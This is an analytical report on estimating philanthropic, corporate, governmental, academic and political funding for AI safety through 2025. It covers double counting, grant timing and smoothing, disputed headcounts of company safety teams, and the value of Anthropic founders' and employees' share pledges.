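Money that one funder gives through another can be counted twice. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. The 2024 table lists the full $10 million for that year under the agency. If half of Open Philanthropy's contribution fell in 2024 and is also included in Open Philanthropy's own line, the table counts $2.5 million twice.

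Removing duplicates can undercount jointly funded grants. Suppose GiveWell lists a $10 million grant to which Open Philanthropy contributed $4 million. If the whole grant is deleted from GiveWell's list because Open Philanthropy's name is on it, the other donors' $6 million is lost. Jacco Rubens's *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a count of grants across all the causes that effective altruists support, gives this as one reason why its totals differ from those of an earlier count. Rubens removed the duplicates by hand from Open Philanthropy's list instead.

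### Choosing the year

In 2021 Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The grant adds $11 million to the 2021 total if it is counted in the year it was committed, or $2.2 million to each year from 2021 to 2025 if it is spread evenly over its term. Spreading out this one grant would lower McAleese's total for 2021 from about $91 million to $82 million.

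In the oldest count, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, Sebastian Farquhar aimed to count money when people spent it. He assumed that researchers who won Future of Life Institute grants in 2015 spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because money takes months to pass through a university. This method comes closer to measuring activity, but the schedule was an average and would be wrong for many individual grants.

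McAleese booked grants when funders made them, which produced a jagged series, and then smoothed it with an exponential moving average. The formula is

smoothed total = α × this year's total + (1 − α) × last year's smoothed total

where α is the weight on the current year. A reader pointed out that McAleese had described the line as a three-year average while giving the current year a weight of only 0.33. By the usual convention, α = 2 ÷ (N + 1) for an average over N years, so a three-year average needs a weight of 0.5. McAleese agreed that 0.33 amounted to averaging over five years, and he changed it to 0.4, which corresponds to four.

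The reader also copied the yearly totals from the 2023 version of the spreadsheet. Applying the formula to these totals, starting from zero in 2014, gives the following series in millions of dollars.

| Year | Grants as booked | Smoothed, α = 0.33 | Smoothed, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 43.2 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| 2018 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| 2019 | 63.8 | 29.4 | 33.4 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
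| 2021 | 90.8 | 47.7 | 53.0 |
| 2022 | 118.7 | 71.3 | 79.3 |

The booked figures exaggerate the swings in the field's funding, falling by 90% in 2018 and then rising fifteenfold. Much of the peak in 2017 is probably one grant. The *Timeline of AI safety* records $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI that year, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit laboratory. Smoothing the figures removes most of the swings.

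Smoothing also makes a growing field look smaller than it is. Even with the corrected weight, the smoothed figure for 2022 is a third below the booked one. The formula also ignores how long a grant lasts. It would spread the Berkeley grant as $4.4 million in the first year, $2.6 million in the second, $1.6 million in the third and ever smaller amounts indefinitely, although the grant was for five years. When a funder publishes the length of each grant, it is better to spread the grant evenly over that period.

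### A decline that was mostly missing data

In November 2025 Rubens could find no summary of effective altruist funding more recent than 2022, so he made one. He combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, SFF and EA Funds with summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. He first took the data to show that grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022, the year FTX collapsed, and that AI was displacing funding for global health. Within days, readers gave him reasons to withdraw part of this interpretation.

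Rubens's treatment of 2025 was one weak point. The year wasn't over, so he judged how complete each database was and scaled it up. GiveWell's seemed complete to the end of June, so he dropped later grants and doubled the rest. This gave roughly $195 million, which a reader noted was well short of the $350 million GiveWell itself expected to grant that year. The estimate was 44% below GiveWell's figure. The method assumes that a funder makes grants evenly through the year and publishes them promptly, and few funders do both.

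Rubens also converted each year's figures to 2025 dollars, using US consumer prices. This is right for comparing what the money could buy, but it makes a fall look steeper than it was in unadjusted dollars. If grants stay at $100 million while prices rise by 10%, the adjusted figures fall from $110 million to $100 million.

The largest gap was in Open Philanthropy's data. One commenter, citing another discussion, wrote that the public database might be missing "as much as half" of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI. Some of the missing grants were awaiting publication, and others would never be published. Totals for recent years in a grants database are therefore nearly always too low, and charts drawn from them tend to show a downturn in the most recent years.

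Rubens then raised Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for unpublished grants and adopted GiveWell's own estimate. He also added two funders he had left out: Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies. He wrote that, with these changes, the data contradicted his conclusion that overall funding was declining. He was right not to replace that conclusion with a growth rate, because the added data cover only recent years and would make funding appear to grow even if it hadn't.

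A reader pointed to better evidence of growth. Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers had included many smaller funders in their count for both 2023 and 2024, and found an increase. According to the reader, most of the increase came through Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund, neither of which was in Rubens's first count.

His claim about causes was also open to dispute. Another commenter compared 2022 with 2024 and found that funding for global health had fallen by 9% and funding for work on the long-term future, which includes AI, by 13%. When Rubens broke down Open Philanthropy's grants, he found more money for AI and about as much for other catastrophic risks as in the previous five years or so. A reader objected that several well-known organisations working on those other risks had shrunk. Both may be right, since the breakdown left out SFF and EA Funds.

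A deeper objection was that a count starting from a fixed list of funders may miss most of the money, because many foundations outside effective altruism support the same charities. Counting from the recipients' side would avoid this problem, but Rubens had looked into it and found the data much harder to get than he expected. In AI safety, the concern applies more to work on the edge of the field than to the big non-profit laboratories, which have long depended on a few known donors. For example, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists a $300,000 grant in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are meetings of leading scientists. The foundation filed the grant under "Special Initiatives", and none of the usual counts include it.

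### The total for 2025

The AI Safety Funder Bulletin has the most recent full-year figures. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund listed the amounts below for 2025. The new funders here are Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools donors' money for urgent grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | Public grant lists of two of its funds |
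| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | A staff member's post, which said "over" this amount |
| SFF | $35 million | Its published recommendations, for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | A forum's profile of the organisation |
| AISTOF | About $15 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | The announced size of one programme |
| Manifund | $6 million | Its own records |
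| LTFF | $1.2 million | Its public grants database |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | |

The column mixes several kinds of flow. SFF's figure is what evaluators recommended, Schmidt's is what it announced, and Coefficient's is mostly commitments, some of which cover several years. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the total, so its figure affects the total far more than the others do.

That line combines $324.3 million from a fund for AI with $85.0 million from a fund for catastrophic risks generally, and not all of the second amount is for AI. The lists also keep changing. When Manifund first published the bulletin, the AI fund's list had 184 grants for 2025, which later rose to 189 as Coefficient added back-dated grants. The general fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks in September 2026, presumably because staff moved some grants to another year or category.

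Nobody outside Coefficient knows how much it gave in 2025 through grants that are missing from the database. A single omission can be large. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, and the grant was still not in the database by November. That is more than the $157 million that all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025.

Overlaps between the lines are smaller. Coefficient's support for BlueDot adds little overlap, because BlueDot had given out only $12,012 by the end of 2025, according to Manifund. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, so that amount is probably counted in both lines. The table also includes about $5.6 million from SFF for causes other than AI, going by the analyst's midpoint.

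Other funders are missing. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants in 2025, worth $7.08 million. The Astralis Foundation raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but it publishes no yearly totals, so Manifund left its 2025 entry blank. Adding the Future of Life Institute's and the Packard Foundation's grants, and removing the AISTOF repeat and SFF's other causes, leaves the total almost unchanged at $566 million. Some of Astralis's money would add to that.

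Changing the scope of Coefficient's line can change the total much more. Replacing its $409 million with the $351 million it reported for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding gives $508 million. Using only its $157 million for technical safety gives $314 million, though the other funders' lines would still include policy and training. "About half a billion dollars" is a fair description of philanthropic grants for AI safety, broadly defined, in 2025, and the data aren't precise enough to support three significant figures.

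### From 2017 to 2025

Farquhar found that two organisations did almost all AI safety work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them, and that more than 50 organisations spent perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. The series below continues from there, but figures on either side of a change in definition are not directly comparable.

| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | Forecast of spending on the work, including safety staff at AI companies |
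| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by effective altruists, as a rough estimate |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | The philosopher Toby Ord's range for spending on AI risk |
| 2021 | $91 million | Grants by the main AI safety funds, booked when made |
| 2022 | $119 million | The same, with FTX's Future Fund |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF only |
| 2024 | $111 million | Those three and six smaller lines, including government and company programmes |
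| 2025 | $566 million | A different list of funders, with a wider definition at the largest |

Most of the differences between the early figures and McAleese's booked totals have simple explanations. McAleese quotes Farquhar's forecast for 2017 as about $9 million, while the version that AI Impacts published has $10.5 million. The higher figure comes from pie charts in which Farquhar assumed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, which probably accounts for most of the gap. McAleese's own spreadsheet has $43.2 million for 2017, or $13.2 million without the OpenAI grant, and some of the money committed that year would have paid for later work.

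The estimate of $40 million for 2019 dates from early 2020 and appears in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which describes it as extremely rough. McAleese's spreadsheet, which uses much the same records, shows $63.8 million for that year. The figures differ because 80,000 Hours used an average of Open Philanthropy's grants over three years. McAleese's totals for 2017 to 2019 average $37 million.

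The fall from 2022 to 2023 is at least partly real. The Future Fund's $32 million in grants ended, and Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants dropped from about $73 million to $46 million. SFF offset some of this by increasing its grants from $7 million to about $30 million. An early count would also have exaggerated this fall. McAleese's spreadsheet had only $30.9 million for 2023 when the reader copied it, compared with about $80 million once the three funders' grants for the year were counted.

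The fivefold jump from 2024 to 2025 comes mostly from a change of definition. McAleese counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, whereas Coefficient's own, broader totals were $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. With Coefficient's totals used for both years, funding from the funders that appear in both counts (Coefficient, SFF, the LTFF and Manifund) roughly doubled, from about $187 million to $393 million. Longview, which McAleese had left out because much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy, also reported that its total more than doubled.

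The SFF data in this comparison is doubtful. McAleese found $19.9 million of SFF grants for all causes in 2024, but Manifund reports that SFF's own website lists $41 million for that year. He may have counted only some of that year's grants. With SFF's own totals for both years, the four funders' giving rose by 83% instead of 111%. A planner can reasonably assume that grants for AI safety roughly doubled in 2025.

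## Spending that grant lists miss: companies, governments, universities and politics

Grant lists leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety researchers. They also miss relevant university research funded from general science budgets, and US political donations, which are publicly recorded elsewhere. Analysts have to estimate most of this spending indirectly, and some of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

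### Safety teams inside AI companies

McAleese estimated what four companies were spending on safety in 2023 by asking what their safety teams would cost as independent non-profits:

annual cost = safety staff × salary × 2

Doubling the salary covers the other costs of employing someone. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30%, and offices, travel and computing add more. McAleese looked at the tax returns of two non-profit research groups. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. He chose 2 as a rule of thumb.

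| Company | All employees | Safety staff | Salary | Cost per person | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture, a London start-up | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

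He put the ranges into a simulation, which gave a total of $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Multiplying the middle of each staff range by the cost per person gives a similar total of $30.5 million. The Anthropic row doesn't follow McAleese's rule, since twice $360,000 is $720,000. Using $720,000 would add $3 million.

The range is probably too narrow. The low ends for the four companies add up to $12 million and the high ends to $73 million. A simulation usually gives a narrower range because, in it, an overestimate for one company often offsets an underestimate for another. But some errors, such as a wrong multiplier, affect every company at once. The total would be $53 million with Redwood's multiplier of 3.3 and $26 million with MIRI's 1.6.

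The staff numbers, which McAleese took from LinkedIn or guessed, are also out of date. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees by May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by The Information. That is 18 times the number in the model, but outsiders can't tell from it how fast the safety team grew.

Two newer counts differ widely. In 2025 McAleese estimated that 85 people worked on technical safety at three of the companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He relied partly on the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that worked on safety full-time. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column published in March. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI,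 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

The counts for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. A few months of hiring can't explain a gap that large, so the definitions probably differ. Mentat points out that Olson's method isn't public and that a "safety" job could mean alignment research, testing a model's safeguards, handling abuse by users or policy work.

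Pay is uncertain too. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes pay packages at AI companies as often worth high hundreds of thousands of dollars and occasionally several million. The next table applies McAleese's formula to both headcounts. The last row assumes average pay of $1 million, doubled to cover other costs.

| Safety staff | Cost per person | Annual cost |
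|---|---|---|
| 85 (McAleese, three companies) | $600,000 | $51 million |
| 373 (Olson, four companies) | $600,000 | $224 million |
| 373 (Olson, four companies) | $2 million | $746 million |

The highest result is almost 15 times the lowest, so the evidence doesn't support a new total for 2025 or 2026. McAleese's $32 million is a reasonable estimate for 2023, but planners shouldn't use it for later years.

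All these versions also leave out most of the cost of computing. McAleese expected his estimate to be too low because he took his multiplier from non-profits that don't train the largest models. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but couldn't separate out the cost of staff. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If safety research used 1% of that, it would have cost about $100 million in three months, or three times McAleese's figure for four companies in a year. The 1% is only an illustration, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

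Even with full access to companies' accounts, it would be hard to decide which spending counts as safety. McAleese mentions OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of what companies contribute to safety. The technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model less likely to behave badly but also makes it a better product. An accountant could reasonably count all, half or none of the cost as safety spending.

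Outside organisations can't apply for the money that companies spend on their own safety teams. For a non-profit drawing up a budget, those teams matter mainly as competitors for staff, so the salaries in McAleese's first table are more useful than his total.

### Government institutes and grants

Governments employ safety researchers and fund others through grants. The amounts they announce may combine both kinds of spending, cover several years or include money from other donors, so they are hard to compare with a foundation's annual grants.

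The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, does both. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the institute. This was initial funding with no annual breakdown, so it can't be treated as a yearly budget. Staff numbers give a rough lower limit on the institute's costs. *The Alignment Project* puts the institute's technical staff at over 100. At $200,000 each, they would cost more than $20 million a year before any large computing bills.

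The same method gives about $10 million a year for the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and $2 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures are guesses at wage costs, not official budgets, and are based on McAleese's 2025 estimates of 50 and 10 staff. He also estimated that the British institute had 50 technical staff, half the number it now reports, so his other two headcounts may be equally inaccurate.

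The British institute's grants are better documented. In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that over £27 million was available through the Alignment Project and that the first grants were going to 60 projects in eight countries. That is an average of about £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

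The size of the British government's share is unclear. The announcement lists 14 outside backers but gives an amount only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. About £21 million came from the institute and the other 13 backers, many of them private or foreign, so the British government supplied less than that. The backers include two other British public funders: the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk research, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science. Because the announcement doesn't say how much each gave, adding ARIA's or UKRI's own research budget to the Alignment Project's total risks counting the same money twice.

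OpenAI's contribution is easy to count more than once. OpenAI announced it as a $7.5 million grant, which the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer. The same gift could therefore be listed under a company, a philanthropic organisation and a government programme, in two currencies.

Some of the support may not be cash. When the project began, the UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for start-ups. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available. Venture funding differs from a grant because the investor expects a share of the company in return. The later announcements don't show how much of the £27 million, if any, is cloud credits or venture funding.

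Forecasters would also be wrong to treat the £27 million as an annual flow. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The table sets the Alignment Project beside smaller or older programmes.

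| Programme | Headline sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, later the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Initial budget, with no annual breakdown |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | One round of grants, partly from companies and philanthropy |
| AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund | £5 million | A whole programme, with up to £200,000 per project |
| AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants | About £4 million | 20 grants of up to £200,000 |
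| US National Science Foundation's safety programme | $20 million | Two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy |

The Challenge Fund pays for work on problems such as criminal misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems. Its figure comes from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The systemic safety grants fund research on what happens when hospitals, energy networks and other services rely on AI. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) gives their total as approximately £4 million. That is what 20 grants would add up to if every recipient got the maximum, so the true sum may be lower. The government had earlier announced £8.5 million for this kind of research, so a count based on that announcement would have been at least twice the amount awarded so far.

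In the United States, the National Science Foundation's programme has $15 million of public money, excluding Open Philanthropy's $5 million. That is $7.5 million a year for 2023 and 2024, but the programme has little bearing on current funding. The total for the newer AI Forge depends on how many university teams it selects. At about $1.5 million per team, ten teams would receive $15 million in total and thirty would receive $45 million.

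### Research at universities

Much government money goes to universities, so adding a total for government grants to a total for university research counts some of it twice. McAleese's figures make this mistake easy. His $43 million for companies and universities in 2023 consists of $32 million for companies, $10 million from the National Science Foundation and $1 million for other academic research. His list of grants for 2024 already includes the foundation's $10 million for that year. If company and university spending stayed the same in 2024, adding the $43 million to the list's $111 million would give $154 million instead of the correct $144 million.

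The $1 million figure is a cautious guess. McAleese's lower bound of $220,000 a year covers only academics connected with effective altruism. His upper bound of $64 million is almost 300 times as high because it also includes relevant work by other academics.

He was trying to measure safety research that the usual AI safety funders don't pay for. He thought those funders supported most of the academic groups that specialise in the subject, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so grant lists already cover them. Much of the rest is research on neighbouring problems, such as understanding how a model reaches its answers or keeping it reliable in unfamiliar situations. The researchers may never call this work AI safety.

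A simple way to estimate its value is

safety contribution = spending on neighbouring research × share of it that counts

McAleese puts the US National Science Foundation's computer science budget at about $1 billion a year. How much of that goes to AI safety depends on what share of the research counts as safety work. If 0.1% counts, the contribution is $1 million. If 1% counts, it is $10 million, and if 6.4% counts, it is $64 million, which is McAleese's upper bound. He didn't derive his bounds this way, but any estimate that includes neighbouring research needs a percentage like this, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

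The researcher Gavin Leech has used this kind of reasoning to argue that universities contribute roughly as much to AI safety as effective altruism does. In his view, academic research is so large that it makes a big contribution even after a heavy discount. McAleese linked to the argument and recommended it, but used the much lower figure for his own total. Leech gives a good reason not to enter zero, but his conclusion depends on a discount that somebody has to choose, so a planner can't use it to decide whether the right figure is $5 million or $50 million.

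Public funding for doctoral training is also hard to count, because only part of it supports safety research. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for doctoral centres in AI, enough for at least 500 students on four-year courses. Spread over four years, that is about £29 million a year, more than the first round of the Alignment Project. But the programme covers health, farming, defence and the creative industries as well as trustworthy AI. If a tenth of the students worked on safety, the relevant amount would be about £3 million a year. Leaving it out would be inconsistent with grant totals that include philanthropic money for training new researchers.

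Counting people instead of money has the same problem. In 2025 McAleese counted 10 people at the Berkeley centre, but a researcher there replied that the number was about 18. He also counted 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A member of staff there thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to the risks of very powerful AI, so that count may have been four times too high.

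### Political and advocacy money

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) advocacy group founded by Republican and Democratic strategists. In July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift and said the group could not use either gift to influence the election of a candidate.

Outsiders know about the $40 million because Anthropic announced it. US law generally doesn't require a 501(c)(4) to name its donors publicly, so another company could give the same amount without appearing in any public record. A total for this kind of money therefore includes only the donors who choose to disclose their gifts.

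Donations to candidates are much easier to trace. Campaigns report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which lists a donor's gifts and employer once the gifts add up to $200. Transformer, a news site whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, analysed the records through March 2026. It found 302 donations from Anthropic employees, totalling more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, totalling more than $300,000. The employer field is sometimes wrong. One person who moved to Anthropic in 2024 was still listed under OpenAI, and their $17,500 in donations made up about 6% of OpenAI's total.

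The law also limits how fast this money can grow, because a person may give a candidate only $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. The median gift from an Anthropic employee was already $3,500, so the total can rise much further only if more employees give or existing donors support more candidates. The three largest donors together gave about $285,000, almost a third of the Anthropic total. About a third of the total also went to two candidates, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who had championed state laws on AI transparency in New York and California.

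Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, must report their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) that keeps its own donors private. They also can't coordinate their advertising with the candidates they support. According to Transformer, AI-related super PACs had directed $25 million towards races involving candidates friendly or hostile to their views on regulation. Anthropic has a committee, AnthroPAC, which had raised $119,019 from employees but had not yet chosen any candidates to support.

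There is a good case for counting the $40 million as safety funding. Public First Action wants companies to disclose how they manage risks, and supports rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Totals for AI safety already include think tanks with similar aims, and a group's tax category is a poor reason to leave it out. A law that applies to every leading developer could achieve more than a $40 million research grant.

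The case against starts with Anthropic's financial interest in the rules. In February Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit, arguing that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is true of the transparency rules, but Public First Action also supports export controls on AI chips, which could hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Some of the group's work aims to keep the United States ahead in AI, which falls outside a narrow definition of safety. The ban on election spending is also weaker than it looks, because if Anthropic's gifts pay for public education that the group would have funded anyway, they free other donors' money for other purposes, including elections.

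Donations to candidates are harder to count as safety funding. The records show where donors work but not why they gave, and a campaign spends the money on staff, rallies and advertising about every issue in the race. Some political donations also offset each other. A reader of Transformer's article pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that has spent millions against Bores. A total that included only donations favouring regulation would measure one side's effort and leave out the opposition's.

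The $40 million fits best on a separate line for advocacy, which has few large funders. It should be included in a total only if that total also covers policy grants. Donations to candidates should be left out.

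## Estimating how much capital is available

People planning several years ahead need to know how much capital donors could still give, as well as what the field receives now in grants and salaries. Much of the new capital consists of shares in two AI companies. At the price investors paid in Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, the shares its founders had pledged to philanthropy were worth $112 billion, about 200 times the $566 million in grants that Manifund counted for 2025. AI safety organisations could have received hardly any of that $112 billion that month.

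### The formula

An estimate of usable capital multiplies six numbers:

usable capital = company value × ownership share × fraction pledged × chance the pledge is kept × share meant for AI safety × share that the owner can sell or give by a chosen date

| Factor | Where the number comes from | How well outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|
| Company value | Share price × number of shares | Well, once the company is listed |
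| Ownership share | The prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public | Well for founders, poorly for small investors |
| Fraction pledged | The donor's own statement | Well, if the donor has made one |
| Chance the pledge is kept | The record of similar pledges | A guess |
| Share meant for AI safety | The donor's statements and earlier gifts | A guess |
| Share that can be sold or given | Agreements that restrict sales | Partly |

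Suppose a donor owns 2% of a company worth $10 billion and has pledged half of that stake. The headline value of the pledge is $100 million. If there is an 80% chance that she honors it, a quarter of the money is for AI safety, and she can sell 40% of the pledged shares this year, the expected amount available for AI safety this year is $8 million.

Multiplying by the chance that a donor keeps a pledge makes the estimate an average over possible outcomes. A donor with a 70% chance of honouring a $10 million pledge will probably give either $10 million or much less, so an organisation that depends on one donor shouldn't budget for $7 million.

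### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In February 2026 a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Transformer put the seven pledges at $37.8 billion, or $5.4 billion each. The pledges later rose in value with the share price, though the founders did not pledge a larger percentage.

| Date and price | Company value | Founders' pledge | Implied stake per founder |
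|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, funding round | $380 billion | $37.8 billion | 1.8% |
| May–June 2026, funding round at $58.90 a share | $965 billion | $79.4 billion | 1.5% |
| 18 November 2026, listing price of $83 | About $1.5 trillion | $112 billion | 1.3% |

The $79.4 billion figure comes from *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and the $112 billion figure comes from the Associated Press. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that, after the listing, the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. The value of the founders' pledge therefore fell from about $150 billion to $118 billion in two trading days. That $32 billion fall is more than 50 times the field's grants for 2025.

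### Why the ownership share fell

Between February and November, Anthropic's value almost quadrupled, but the value of the pledge only tripled because the company had issued many new shares, which reduced the founders' stake.

Anthropic published the founders' share counts on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists between 232 million and 244 million shares for each founder, or 1.69 billion in total. Lichtenberg estimates that Anthropic had about 16.9 billion fully diluted shares on 30 June, a count that includes the shares that would be created if staff used all their stock options and lenders converted their loans into shares. On that basis, each founder owned about 1.4%.

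New shares sold at the listing explain the further drop to 1.3%. Anthropic (2026) offered 956 million new shares when it set the price, and announced two days later that the banks running the sale had bought another 147 million. Seven technology companies also paid $26 billion for shares in a private sale at the same time, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At $83 each, that would be about 313 million shares. These sales bring the total to roughly 18.4 billion shares, and the average founder's 241 million shares are 1.3% of that.

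The earlier drop from 1.8% to 1.4% is harder to explain. The round in May and June raised $65 billion, or 6.7% of the company's value after the round, which would have reduced a 1.8% stake to only about 1.7%. The rest of the drop may come from shares issued to staff, or the February figure may have been too high. Transformer's figure matches a Forbes estimate of just over 1.8% per founder, made before the founders' share counts were public.

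Another possibility is that Forbes left out shares that didn't exist yet. After the listing Anthropic had 13.4 billion issued shares, and an average founder owned 1.8% of those. The same person therefore owned 1.8% or 1.3% of Anthropic on the same day, depending on the count. Multiplying the 1.8% by $1.5 trillion, which is a fully diluted value, would put the pledges at $151 billion, or 35% too much. It's safer to skip percentages when the share count is available:

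1.69 billion shares × $83 × 80% = $112 billion

Two smaller uncertainties remain. Each founder's total includes about 2.8 million stock options and shares still to be earned, and options are worth less than shares because the holder has to pay to turn them into shares. The founders may also have sold some shares at the listing, but no more than 1.4% of their combined stake, because all existing holders together sold only 23.6 million shares.

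### Will the founders give, and to what?

Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when to give or to whom.

The record of similar promises gives some reason for doubt. In 2010 some of the richest people in the world signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to donate most of their wealth. Allardice and Goldberg call the follow-through underwhelming (*AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, 2026). They run GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, and Founders Pledge, so they have an interest in donors giving sooner. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, is more hopeful about this group. He told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to give away their fortunes, but that fears about AI should make these donors act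 faster (AsiaOne, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

The founders also have less reason than most to keep their shares. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Each founder can give away 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and remain part of that arrangement, so they could fulfill the pledge without losing this power.

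There is less evidence about how much would go to AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay in which he worried about extreme concentration of wealth, so the money could go to reducing poverty or supporting workers rather than to safety research. In 2026 Anthropic itself promised $50 million to San Francisco Bay Area non-profits and $150 million for a fellowship that places workers in non-profits. It has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and gave $40 million to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards. That $40 million is 9% of the $440 million total. A company's gifts are a weak guide to what seven individuals will do, but they are a reason not to assume that most of the money is for AI safety.

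The next table applies three sets of guesses to the founders' pledge. It assumes that the founders are free to sell all their shares, which will be true by 18 November 2027.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge at $83 a share | $112 billion | $112 billion | $112 billion |
| Chance the pledge is kept | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share meant for AI safety | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| **Capital for AI safety** | **$2.8 billion** | **$11.8 billion** | **$40 billion** |

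The highest result is 14 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from two guesses. Better data on the share price or the number of shares would barely narrow the range, but it could narrow a lot if one founder named a cause. Even the lowest result is five times the grants counted for 2025, although it is a total that might take decades to reach the field.

### Employees' pledges and the company match

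Anthropic employees can pledge shares to charity, and the company matches the pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges 1,000 shares therefore directs 4,000 to charity, worth $332,000 at the listing price. About half the staff take part.

Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, for which the company would contribute roughly $53 billion. Both figures assume a share price of about $95. They would be consistent if the higher rate applied to $15 billion of the pledges and the lower rate to the other $8 billion. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in November 2026. If all the pledges came from current staff, they would average nearly $9 million per participant, so a fairly small number of early employees probably account for much of the total.

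Anthropic recorded expenses of $541 million for the match in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a non-cash expense in the figures that Anthropic showed to prospective investors, meaning that the company gave shares rather than money. The $541 million is therefore a flow of company contributions and doesn't show how much charities received or spent that year. Some of those shares are probably also part of TechCrunch's $53 billion, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

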